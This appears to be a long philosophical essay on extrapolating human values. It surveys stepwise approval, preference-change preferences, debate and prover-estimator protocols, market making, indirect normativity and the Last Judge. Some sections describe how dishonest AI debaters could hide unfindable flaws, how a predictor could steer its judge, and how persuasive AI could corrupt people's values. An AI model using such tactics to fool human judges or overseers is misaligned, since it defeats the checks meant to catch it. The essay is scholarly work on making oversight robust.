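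In two papers on preference change, which influences count depends on people's wishes about what may change their wishes, called preference-change preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission, whether or not the person notices.

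On this approach, Fred might permit books, travel and conversation, and forbid pills, hypnosis and spinning spirals. The extrapolator could then exclude the murder pill without having to decide what value is. Someone else could give it a different list.

Fred's list of permitted influences includes books, so it includes the egoist novel. If the extrapolator tells him that this novel would make him an egoist, he may want to withdraw his permission. But if he can do that whenever he dislikes how a book would change his views, he is choosing conclusions rather than influences, and he will probably end up with roughly the opinions he has now. If he can't, he has agreed to effects he never considered.

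Carlsmith raises several objections to relying on people's actual attitudes in this way. One is that people are internally divided about procedures, as they are about everything else. Fred may trust solitary reflection on some days and arguments with friends on others, depending on the weather or what he read last. Using a further procedure to settle this would be like telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to use the best method to vote on it.

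Fred may also form his view only as the extrapolator questions him. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses two people whose moral choices shifted gradually, and suggests that they may still have been working out their preferences. If so, an AI should go by their later choices. But a person's choices could also shift gradually because the questions were steering them.

People can also choose procedures badly, for example by agreeing to look at the spirals. Ordinarily, someone who learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up something they cherish can take this as a reason to doubt the method, but they can't do so if their advance choice is final. It is also unclear why wishes about procedures should outrank other wishes, since Fred's hatred of Steve and his wish not to hate him are both desires.

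Finally, some people would choose rules that keep them ignorant. A believer might forbid all evidence against their religion, and an extrapolator that presented it anyway would overrule the person it was supposed to consult. The believer might not have made this choice if they had known more, but an extrapolator that ignores the choice for that reason is consulting a better-informed version of the believer instead of the actual one.

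### Approval afterwards

The improved believer could instead give a verdict at the end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a condition of this kind for AI systems that affect what people want. The condition depends on how far the person supports a course of events, based on the preferences they hold at a chosen later time. It uses later preferences because people regret some things they wanted in the moment and are glad of others that felt hard at the time. The condition could cover a period instead of a single date.

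Asking whether a person approves afterward makes sense for a hard year of training, but it is a poor test of what changed someone's values, because the change can produce the approval. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash you into maximizing paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as the moment you saw the truth. This is self-ratification, in which a process produces a person who approves of that process.

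People converted to egoism by a novel are glad they read it, and egoists converted to altruism by another novel would be just as glad. Each novel passes if the people it converted judge it, but may well fail if the other novel's converts do. Asking them again ten years later won't help if the conversion lasts.

Disapproval is somewhat better evidence than approval. If someone still resents an influence that had every chance to make them approve of it, something has probably gone wrong. The daughter whose father made her feel too guilty to visit New York may resent what he did for years. But regret can mislead too, since someone who joins a cult may come to regret having gone to university.

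Yudkowsky also gives more weight to a distant self's "no" than to its "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Such a rule would reduce the damage a corrupted future self could do by demanding things, though that self could still block things we would be right to do. Yudkowsky was not sure the rule belonged in the initial design, and later in the same text he treats it as something humanity might choose for itself.

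### Small steps

In stepwise approval, Fred approves a slightly changed Fred, who approves the next, and so on. This seems to avoid relying too much on either the first Fred or the last. Each step covers a short distance in Yudkowsky's sense, so each Fred would readily agree to it. Enough of these steps might take Fred through his whole crash course.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* has a story that shows what can go wrong. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He then accepts a million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

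Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most five percentage points less reluctant to murder than he is now. The original Gandhi takes five pills and stops at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% is comfortable with 90%, so he takes five more. After a hundred pills, Gandhi has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder, even though nobody deceived him and every version of him approved the next one.

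An extrapolator that needs approval can often get it by dividing a change into smaller steps. Gandhi would refuse a single pill that took away 30 points, but he would consent to six stages of five points each.

In the story, Gandhi can protect himself by committing in advance to a limit, known as a Schelling fence. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. An AI might enforce the limit more reliably. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, assuming the person can't switch it off. So the fence works only if the later Gandhi no longer controls the process.

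Like pills, reasoning can change a person's values in small steps. Stuart Armstrong imagines his own extrapolation as a series of versions of himself. The first wants to value other people more. The second becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts caring more about animals. The third wonders why he should value humans above animals at all. The seventh values inanimate objects and dislikes seeing anyone destroy them.

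In the discussion of *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), one reader imagines showing its sequence of steps to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step it should have forbidden, and by what general rule. The reader isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

Other readers thought better reasoning would have broken the chain. For example, the boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures may be vague, but that doesn't make all living things equally sentient. This is a fair criticism of Armstrong's sequence, and a smarter Armstrong might have noticed the mistake, but Gandhi's sequence contains no such mistake.

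### Should the first self have a veto?

The extrapolator could show the original person the whole sequence of changes in advance and make none of them if he objects to the final result. Gandhi would see that taking pill after pill would turn him into a murderer, and he would either refuse the first pill or insist on a binding limit to how many he could take.

The reader who suggested a rule like this for CEV saw that it had a drawback, because a committed racist would never accept a non-racist version of his values, even one he would have reached by learning more and correcting his biases. Yudkowsky makes the point by imagining Americans in 1800 looking ahead to America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

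A fence has the same problem. Imagine a slaveholder whose confidence that slavery is acceptable falls by five percentage points each time he hears a former slave describe their life. If he has sworn, like Gandhi, to stop at 95%, he will hear only one such account. Gandhi and the slaveholder move away from their starting points in equal steps. We think Gandhi is becoming corrupt and the slaveholder is learning, but we don't base that judgment on the number or size of the steps.

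The reader's compromise was to allow at most two or three steps, with the option of changing the number later. This should prevent the strangest endpoints while leaving some room for growth, but it also limits how much a slaveholder can learn.

Another reader argued that the first self should get no vote until he has gone through all the arguments, since he may not realize what his own values imply. A third compared the first self to children who learn that they will grow up to care more about work than play, and look for a way to prevent it. We wouldn't usually let children make that decision. But once he has gone through all the arguments, he is no longer the first self, and if one of them was a trick, it has already influenced his vote.

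One proposal is that the first self could debate the last one and approve the change only if he ends up convinced. A sceptical reader asked what would stop the last self from using hypnosis, since he might come from a society that considers it the kindest and most efficient way to explain things to less intelligent people. The reply was that neither self may use a method the other would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. That is a reasonable rule for a debate, but it relies on the two selves' standards of fairness, and the extrapolation may have changed those too.

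### Learning to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, starts instead from how much control people have while their values are changing. She gives two examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music as deeply as a friend of his does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses psychological techniques and drugs to make her love it.

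Most people would call Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, even though both end up with the same harmless taste for jazz. Ammann concludes that legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are good. Her criterion is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the process. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave.

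Ammann also describes Finley, whose video recommendations gradually fill with jazz until Finley becomes obsessed with it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann considers this case partly legitimate and partly not, and offers her criterion as a starting point, not a complete account.

Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma for anyone who claims to have changed their own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out what they were already committed to. If they don't, the change isn't the person's own doing. Callard's answer is that the change can depend on the value the person is trying to acquire, rather than on the values they already have. Daniel doesn't yet love jazz, but he suspects he is missing something, and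 his dim sense of what it might offer gives him a reason to keep listening.

This separates Daniel from Elsa fairly well. It is harder to apply to the altruist who picks up the egoist novel with a vague sense that there is more to life than serving others. That reader might be aspiring to something, like Daniel, or just be tired. A cult could also first make its recruits suspect that they are missing something, then let them pursue it freely.

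One reader of Ammann's essay raised the case of antidepressants, which can change what people care about by acting directly on the brain. Few of us would call them illegitimate for that reason. This may be because people take them voluntarily, but consent doesn't seem to be enough if the person couldn't foresee the result. For example, a patient who had a rare reaction and developed schizophrenia would also have taken the pills voluntarily.

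Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might want such a change both before and after it, even though they couldn't alter course in between. Ammann concedes that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war. She thinks this drawback is still worth accepting, because giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. She also doubts that we can appeal to what a person's fully extrapolated self would endorse, since there may be several such selves and we don't know what they would endorse.

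She thinks preventing change can also do harm. A society that stopped people from pursuing new values would wrong them, and an AI could have a similar effect by accident. In her example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only what he already values, he may never discover anything that would have surprised him.

### Who chose the friend?

Daniel's friend took him to the concert, and he could find other music, friends and opinions without her help. A simulated Daniel might be free to walk out of any concert, but he could find only what the extrapolator had put in his world, including the friend.

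We could reply that nobody chooses their whole environment. The real Daniel didn't choose his century or his native language, and we still think his love of jazz is his own. But he met many people with different aims, and none of them could rerun his life with a different friend if the first failed to interest him in jazz.

The extrapolator could give a simulated person something closer to real control by letting them ask for any book, visit any place, question anyone, and end the process. They would need to know that they could do these things, and therefore that they are in a simulation. That knowledge could also change the result, because someone who knows that the feud isn't real may think about it more calmly than the avenger would. One of Carlsmith's readers makes a similar point about reflection in a world without urgent problems.

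The extrapolator would also have to respect what each copy decides. Suppose it gives the egoist novel to 1,000 copies of an altruist, who can all stop reading whenever they like. After reading half of it, 900 stop and remain altruists, while the other 100 finish it and become egoists. If the extrapolator counts only the copies that finished, it will report that the person is really an egoist. It will have decided the result by choosing which copies to count, even though nobody interfered with any copy's self-determination.

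If the extrapolator counts all 1,000, altruism wins easily, but that may be because the novel is long. The extrapolator has to decide whether a reader who stops is rejecting egoism or is just tired.

### Who checks the checkers?

Each method relies on a version of the person whose judgement nobody has checked. The natural response is to have other copies of the person check it. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, and why the second group doesn't need checking too. If each copy needs ten checkers, the sixth level of checking requires a million.

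Defining the right procedure as the one you would choose after undergoing it is circular, and if a procedure qualifies whenever the people who undergo it would choose it, brainwashing can qualify too. Yudkowsky avoids the circle by starting from the person as they are now. The process works out what Fred would mean by "wisdom" if he knew more and thought faster, then what this wiser Fred would mean by it, and so on until the answer stops changing, keeping track of how far it has moved from the present Fred. This gives the process a definite starting point, but it is also a series of steps that each Fred approves, as in the Gandhi example.

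We can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to nearly the same values, so that the details won't matter. If so, the extrapolator can stop checking once further checks no longer change the answer. A reader of Armstrong's essay thought too much agreement would be a bad sign, because if ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, the process would be determining the results more than the people were. Another replied that there might be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. Both could be right about different processes, and we can't tell which kind we have by counting the endpoints.

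Some people might argue that we should bet on convergence anyway. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, we gain by following it, and if it doesn't, one result is as good as another, so we lose nothing. One of Carlsmith's readers objects that this argument works only for people who don't yet have firm values. A committed altruist who trusts a procedure and ends up an egoist has lost something they cared about.

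We could also accept that there is no single answer. Some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald, and a person's possible idealized selves may agree on a lot despite their differences. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. The extrapolator could act where nearly all of them agree and leave the rest to the living person. It could tell the avenger not to burn down the whole city, but it might have no advice about the Capulets.

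If we want more than this, somebody has to choose where the process stops. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would make such choices and that these could shape the distant future. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He expects that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any that led to a good place to live. But an altruist and an egoist may disagree about which places are good to live in.

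Carlsmith would give the choice to the present person. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. What the friend would want after a certain process is just a fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith treats idealized selves as advisers, and trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

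This seems a sensible attitude for a person who can hear the advice and think it over. It is harder for an AI to adopt on someone's behalf, because the AI has to act for some version of that person. If Fred tells it to stop after ten simulated years, and in the twelfth he would have realized that he was keeping slaves, the AI will act for a slaveholder. But if he tells it to continue for fifty, it may act for someone he would have gone to great lengths to avoid becoming.

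## Can the process be designed so that bad arguments lose?

If an AI lets Fred decide when to stop, the outcome depends on which version of Fred it asks. Designers could instead write rules under which persuaders don't benefit from misleading him. They might give every persuader an opponent who benefits from exposing its deception, or keep persuaders away from Fred and have somebody inspect the result before the AI acts on it.

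### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the best-known design of this kind. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which AI gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The AIs choose their own answers, so both can give the same one.

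Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after every statement, but never has to hear about beaches or February temperatures. Because a single flaw is enough to lose, the debate can follow one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones.

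Irving and colleagues work out how far debate could go in theory by replacing the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI gives it solutions to check, it can answer those in NP, a class that mathematicians believe is larger. Each further exchange between the debaters can add another level of difficulty. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly, the program can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

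For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them all, so Alice also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

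Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with an AI judge that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to. An extrapolator that stages debates should therefore make both sides commit to a conclusion early.

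Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They suggest keeping statements short, so that no single one can distort the judge's thinking much before the opponent points out the attempted manipulation. They would also ask for the judge's opinion at several points, because the debate hasn't worked if that opinion is still changing back and forth at the end.

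### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The PSPACE result assumes he does, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people with ordinary abilities debated physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

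Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which claim is false could also find the factors, by repeating the question for smaller and smaller ranges.

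The same trick works on ordinary questions. A debater defending a conclusion looks for a smaller claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and would otherwise have about an even chance of being true. The debater argues that this claim supports the conclusion, then finds another. If the conclusion is false, about five of ten such claims will be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

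Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps, as they would if the whole argument were sound. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

An avenger might hear hundreds of small claims about who provoked whom in the feud, all leading to the conclusion that the Capulets will never keep a truce. An opponent with good reason to think they would keep one might still be unable to find the false claim.

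Barnes and Christiano did block some other tricks. Under one of their rules, the organizers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't reinterpret an ambiguous remark to suit its side. The rule wouldn't expose a false step in the history of the feud if the debater who included it didn't know it was false.

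### The prover and the estimator

One way to avoid hidden flaws is to make debaters write out their whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to produce the full argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

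*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes short debates in which the two AIs have different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. She gains if Bob's next estimates show that he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they show the opposite. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

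Suppose Alice defends the false claim about RSA-2048 by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and saying that each range contains no factor. For simplicity, assume that exactly one range does contain a factor and neither AI knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she has no good way to show that 90% is unreasonable, so she expects to gain very little. Alice now has to show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, and he no longer has to find the flaw.

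Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob with comparable computing power can stop her from gaining, on average, from wrong answers. But the bound on Bob's computation rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step. Going from two to ten multiplies it by about 84 million, so Alice must divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

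An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable. Stable means that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Flaws in a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority. If a random quarter are flawed, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being flawed, but the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion is four times as likely to fail as any one of those studies, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, *ρ* is 100, because each step could have only a 1% chance of error even when the proof is certain to contain one.

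A high *ρ* also means that training takes more debates before the AIs learn anything useful. The number needed grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An extrapolator using it would leave the avenger's values alone when the only case for changing them was a long chain of delicate steps. This would block much sophistry, but also any moral insight that people can reach only through such a chain.

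These guarantees concern average payoffs during training, so they don't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The result is purely mathematical so far, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

### What would an honest debater say about revenge?

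In this theorem, human judgement supplies the correct answers to the simplest questions, and the rest of the argument depends on those answers. That is reasonable when a debate ends with the question of whether 7 is prime, but a debate about the feud might end with the question of whether a murdered brother's claim outweighs the life of a stranger with the killer's surname.

An argument with three premises, all essential, has a *ρ* of only 3, so stability isn't the main obstacle here. The main obstacle is that if the avenger answers that the brother's claim does outweigh the stranger's life, even a perfectly run debate will build on that answer as though it were a mathematical fact.

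The theorem also treats the judge as a fixed function, which gives the same answer to a question every time. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers gave verdicts on moral cases that changed with the order of the cases. A debater who chooses which case comes first could exploit this.

It is also unclear what honesty requires of the debaters. For a moral realist, an honest debater argues for the moral truth. But training rewards answers that the judge accepts, so the AI learns to defend the truth only where the judge can recognize it. For a subjectivist, an honest debater reports what the avenger would value after a suitable idealization. If that idealization just means hearing this debate, the winning side is honest by definition.

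Barnes and Christiano found that people could argue endlessly over whether a statement was true, so they asked judges which of two answers was better. An extrapolator could also ask judges to compare answers, which would avoid the question of whether moral claims can be true. But the avenger's grandmother and the philosopher would still disagree about what makes one answer better.

Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate to identify a photograph of a cat and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. This experiment would be useful where people already agree about what counts as bias, but we couldn't use it to find out whether the avenger's loyalty to a brother is a bias.

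A debate about values might still be useful if it ends with an admission that the answer is unknown. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI that successfully argues that a question has no clear answer, for example because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To win, the other AI would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Similarly, a debater could show that the avenger has never decided how much loyalty matters. The difficulty is preventing debaters from winning on every question by arguing that it has no clear answer.

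### Predicting where the judge will end up

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different contest in 2020, called market making. One AI, the predictor, states how likely the judge is to accept a claim after hearing all the arguments. This prediction is like the price in a betting market on the judge's final opinion. Another AI, the adversary, sees the prediction and offers an argument it expects will change it. The predictor revises its prediction, the adversary tries again, and after enough rounds the judge gives a verdict. Training rewards the predictor for how close its predictions were to that verdict throughout, and the adversary for how far it moved them.

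Suppose the adversary has a clever but bad argument for egoism. An inexperienced predictor raises its forecast that the judge will accept egoism from 20% to 80%. The adversary gains from this change, and can gain again by exposing its own trick, which brings the forecast back to 20%. A well-trained predictor foresees this and doesn't raise its forecast, so the adversary gains nothing from the trick. After training, developers can ask for just the first forecast.

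The design assumes that the adversary can find the rebuttal, that the judge will accept it, and that the predictor won't influence the judge to make its own forecasts come true. To prevent such influence, Hubinger proposes training the predictor so that its only objective is the accuracy of its current prediction.

Even if all this works, the judge's final view may be stable for bad reasons. Suppose ten reports address whether the Capulets would keep a truce. Each of the seven favourable reports should double the odds that they would, and each of the three unfavourable ones should halve them. Starting from even odds, a perfect reasoner would end at 16 to 1 in favour, or about a 94% chance that they would keep it. But this judge ignores contrary reports once the odds reach 4 to 1 either way. If the favourable reports come first, the judge ends at 128 to 1 in favour, or about 99%. If the unfavourable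 ones come first, the judge ends at 8 to 1 against, or about 11%, and dismisses all seven favourable reports.

Both of these views are stable because the adversary has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. In a simplified contest where the adversary decides only which kind of report comes first, it will choose the kind that moves the judge further from the prediction. The predictor then does best by guessing about 55%, halfway between the two outcomes. Developers who ask for the first prediction will therefore get an answer close to even odds, although the evidence strongly favours a truce.

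A change in values can also make the judge stop considering arguments. For example, if the adversary convinces the judge that nothing matters, the judge will see no reason to consider the rebuttal. The predictor can forecast this perfectly, and the forecast will be stable because the judge has stopped thinking about the question.

### Leaving the persuader out

Debate and market making both try to make persuaders check one another. In 2012, Paul Christiano described an approach without persuaders, known as indirect normativity. It starts with a precise mathematical description of one person's brain. The designers then define a hypothetical situation in which that person is in a simple simulated environment with a computer of unlimited power. The person can think for as long as they like, run simulations and consult copies of themselves. Eventually they write a formula that scores possible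 futures, and the real AI tries to bring about a future with a high score.

The AI can reason about what the person would probably type without running this simulation, much as a mathematician can estimate a quantity without calculating it exactly. No teacher or adviser talks to the simulated person, and no extrapolator fills a library for them.

Christiano later described a scheme that demands less of each simulated person. Someone has limited time to answer a question but can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. The avenger might ask one copy how feuds usually end and another what the brother would have wanted. Each copy sees only its own question and works for perhaps an hour, so nobody can wear it down over simulated decades.

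Designers can make manipulation harder by limiting the length of the messages between copies. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a billion possible three-word messages, and an AI could test how a copy reacts to each. There are 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-word messages, too many to test. But the limit also restricts what the copies can learn from one another, and three words can't convey what a reader might gain from the egoist novel.

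Keeping outsiders away doesn't prevent the person's own mistakes. A million copies of the avenger all loved the same brother, and they may all overlook the same objection to revenge. With an unlimited computer, the person can also search for the argument that convinces them most. This repeats the search for the strongest of a thousand arguments, with nobody present to object. They might also simulate a much cleverer being to ask for advice, which would bring back the persuader that the design was supposed to remove.

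Computer engineer Wei Dai has pointed out that the idealized people may look after themselves instead of the people they speak for. For example, a copy of the avenger may avoid a painful simulated experience, such as meeting the Capulets' orphans, even if the real avenger's decision depends on what the copy would learn from it. Dividing the work into one-hour tasks adds to the problem, because no copy can find out in an hour what twenty years of peace would be like.

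### Keeping dangerous arguments away

An AI could also protect people who are still exposed to persuaders. It would read everything before Fred did and hold back anything likely to damage his judgement. This seems fine for a spiral of pixels, but with arguments the AI would have to distinguish those that would damage Fred's judgement from those that should change his mind. If it could do that reliably, an extrapolator with the same ability would hardly need a filter.

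People may want such filters anyway. Christian parents might teach their children at home with an AI tutor that answers every doubt and screens out whatever might weaken their faith. Today, such children usually grow up to meet other people and read other books. The tutor could stay with them for life and then teach their own children, so the family might hold exactly the same beliefs in the year 3000. The parents may sincerely think that the outside world is full of manipulative arguments, and once AIs can write very persuasive ones, they may often be right.

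An AI extrapolating the values of a child from this family could remove the filter, but that would expose the simulated child to arguments that the real child has never learned to resist. If it kept the filter, the endpoint would mostly reflect what the parents had chosen.

Nora Ammann argues against blocking legitimate change by extending one of John Stuart Mill's arguments for free speech. People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds again. She also uses John Rawls's idea of designing a society without knowing who you will be in it. Someone who might turn out to be the home-schooled child would want that child to be able to leave.

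Ammann also describes a subtler problem, based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people turn what they care about into an explicit measure, they pay less attention to whatever the measure leaves out. A school that relies on grades may stop noticing curiosity. A recruiter who reads an unusual job application may realize that the company has been looking for the wrong things, but an AI that applies fixed criteria will reject it. A filter for arguments likewise blocks reasons that don't fit its definition of a good reason, so its designers never see the arguments that would have shown them what the definition was missing.

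One of Ammann's readers rejected her premise, saying that our most basic values are the ones we never want to change, and that what we call changes of value are really changes in how we pursue them. If so, a filter that protected only those basic values would do no harm. But the reader admitted that people are confused about which of their values are basic, so somebody would have to work that out before building the filter.

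A milder filter could delay arguments instead of blocking them. It might hold back the egoist novel until the simulated reader knew the main objections to egoism. No argument would be permanently out of reach, but the filter would still control the order in which people meet ideas. A reader who has spent years studying objections to egoism may be unable to take the novel seriously.

### The Last Judge

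Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, who would check the result after the process has run. As Arbital describes it, one volunteer looks at the outcome and sends either a 1, which tells the AI to proceed, or a 0, which tells it to stop. After a 0, the programmers learn nothing else. Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

The secrecy keeps the programmers from changing the outcome. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build an extrapolation process, look at what it would do, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they could edit the result, they would put the deaths back. But if they refused to look at all, a mistake in their design might turn the world into paperclips. A single yes-or-no decision lets someone reject a disaster like that without letting anyone edit the result.

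It works only if the judge can recognize a disaster and doesn't mistake moral progress for one. A Greek judge would probably have sent a 0 in response to moral progress. A podcast episode from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, discussed the related danger that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. The judge could also make the opposite error and approve a disaster, since a siren world would look wonderful to them.

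Repeated attempts make that second error more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad outcomes, and the designers submit a dozen bad versions, fixing whatever they can guess was wrong after each rejection. The judge then has a 46% chance of approving at least one. Arbital similarly warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

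Arbital also describes a check that doesn't need a living judge. It is meant for a world in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors, and these extrapolated contributors would vote yes or no on the plan extrapolated from everyone. If they voted no, the AI would recalculate everyone's plan without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had the power. They would then vote again, and a second no would shut the AI down.

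This might help if the contributors differ from everyone else in what they care about most. It would help much less if a forceful bad argument persuaded the 90% to favour slavery. The contributors would go through the same process and hear the same argument, so they would probably approve the plan too. A living judge who has never heard the argument is at least independent of it.

### Does the AI need a theory of philosophy first?

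The debate judge, the filter and the Last Judge all need some ability to recognize good reasoning about values. Dai thinks this ability needs a theory behind it. He calls the subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what counts as doing it well.

In a discussion of his essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) considers two technical approaches the most promising ways to stop AI from corrupting people's values. One is to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other is to have the AI take its standards from idealized humans and use them to undo the corruption of real people once it is powerful enough.

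Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the same discussion about corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps its overseers and accepts their corrections. He expects overseers who care about philosophy to tell the AI to be careful with their values. The AI could delay asking questions that might corrupt the overseers until it had helped work out a theory of what corrupts people. Shah thinks deliberate corruption is more a problem of incentives, which strategy and policy work might solve.

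Dai replied that companies will compete for users, who may be much less careful than Shah's overseers. In a fast-moving world, the AI might also need to ask about many things before anyone knew which questions were safe. Since metaphilosophy is a branch of philosophy, AI probably won't be much help with it if people have made little progress by the time AI reaches human level.

Shah saw no argument for that last claim. He suggested that AI might have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, though he called this intuition fragile. History gives him some support, because people proved theorems for centuries before anyone had a good theory of proof. But they could usually check one another's proofs, and moral arguments are much harder to check.

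In a later exchange, Shah hoped that an AI could mostly recognize philosophy optimized for persuasion, or at least present counterarguments persuasively. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to tell such philosophy from correct philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. He also thought that your friends might stop sending you arguments if your AI answered each one by persuading you of the opposite.

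Shah instead proposed that your AI warn you before you read an argument. Suppose a friend sends you a letter in favour of egoism. Your AI may not know whether anyone optimized the letter, but it may know strong counterarguments that the letter leaves out. It could tell you that the letter looks one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced you of the opposite, and then ask whether you still want to read it.

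Dai answered that bad counterarguments can persuade people too, so the AI would always know of some and would give the warning every time. You also couldn't safely read the counterarguments to judge them. This objection is serious, because a warning that comes with every letter doesn't help you judge any particular one. The AI could make the warning more informative by reporting how hard it had to search. If the third letter it drafted would have converted you to altruism, your conversion to egoism means little. If it had to draft three million, the original letter may contain something unusual, though that could be an insight or an exploit.

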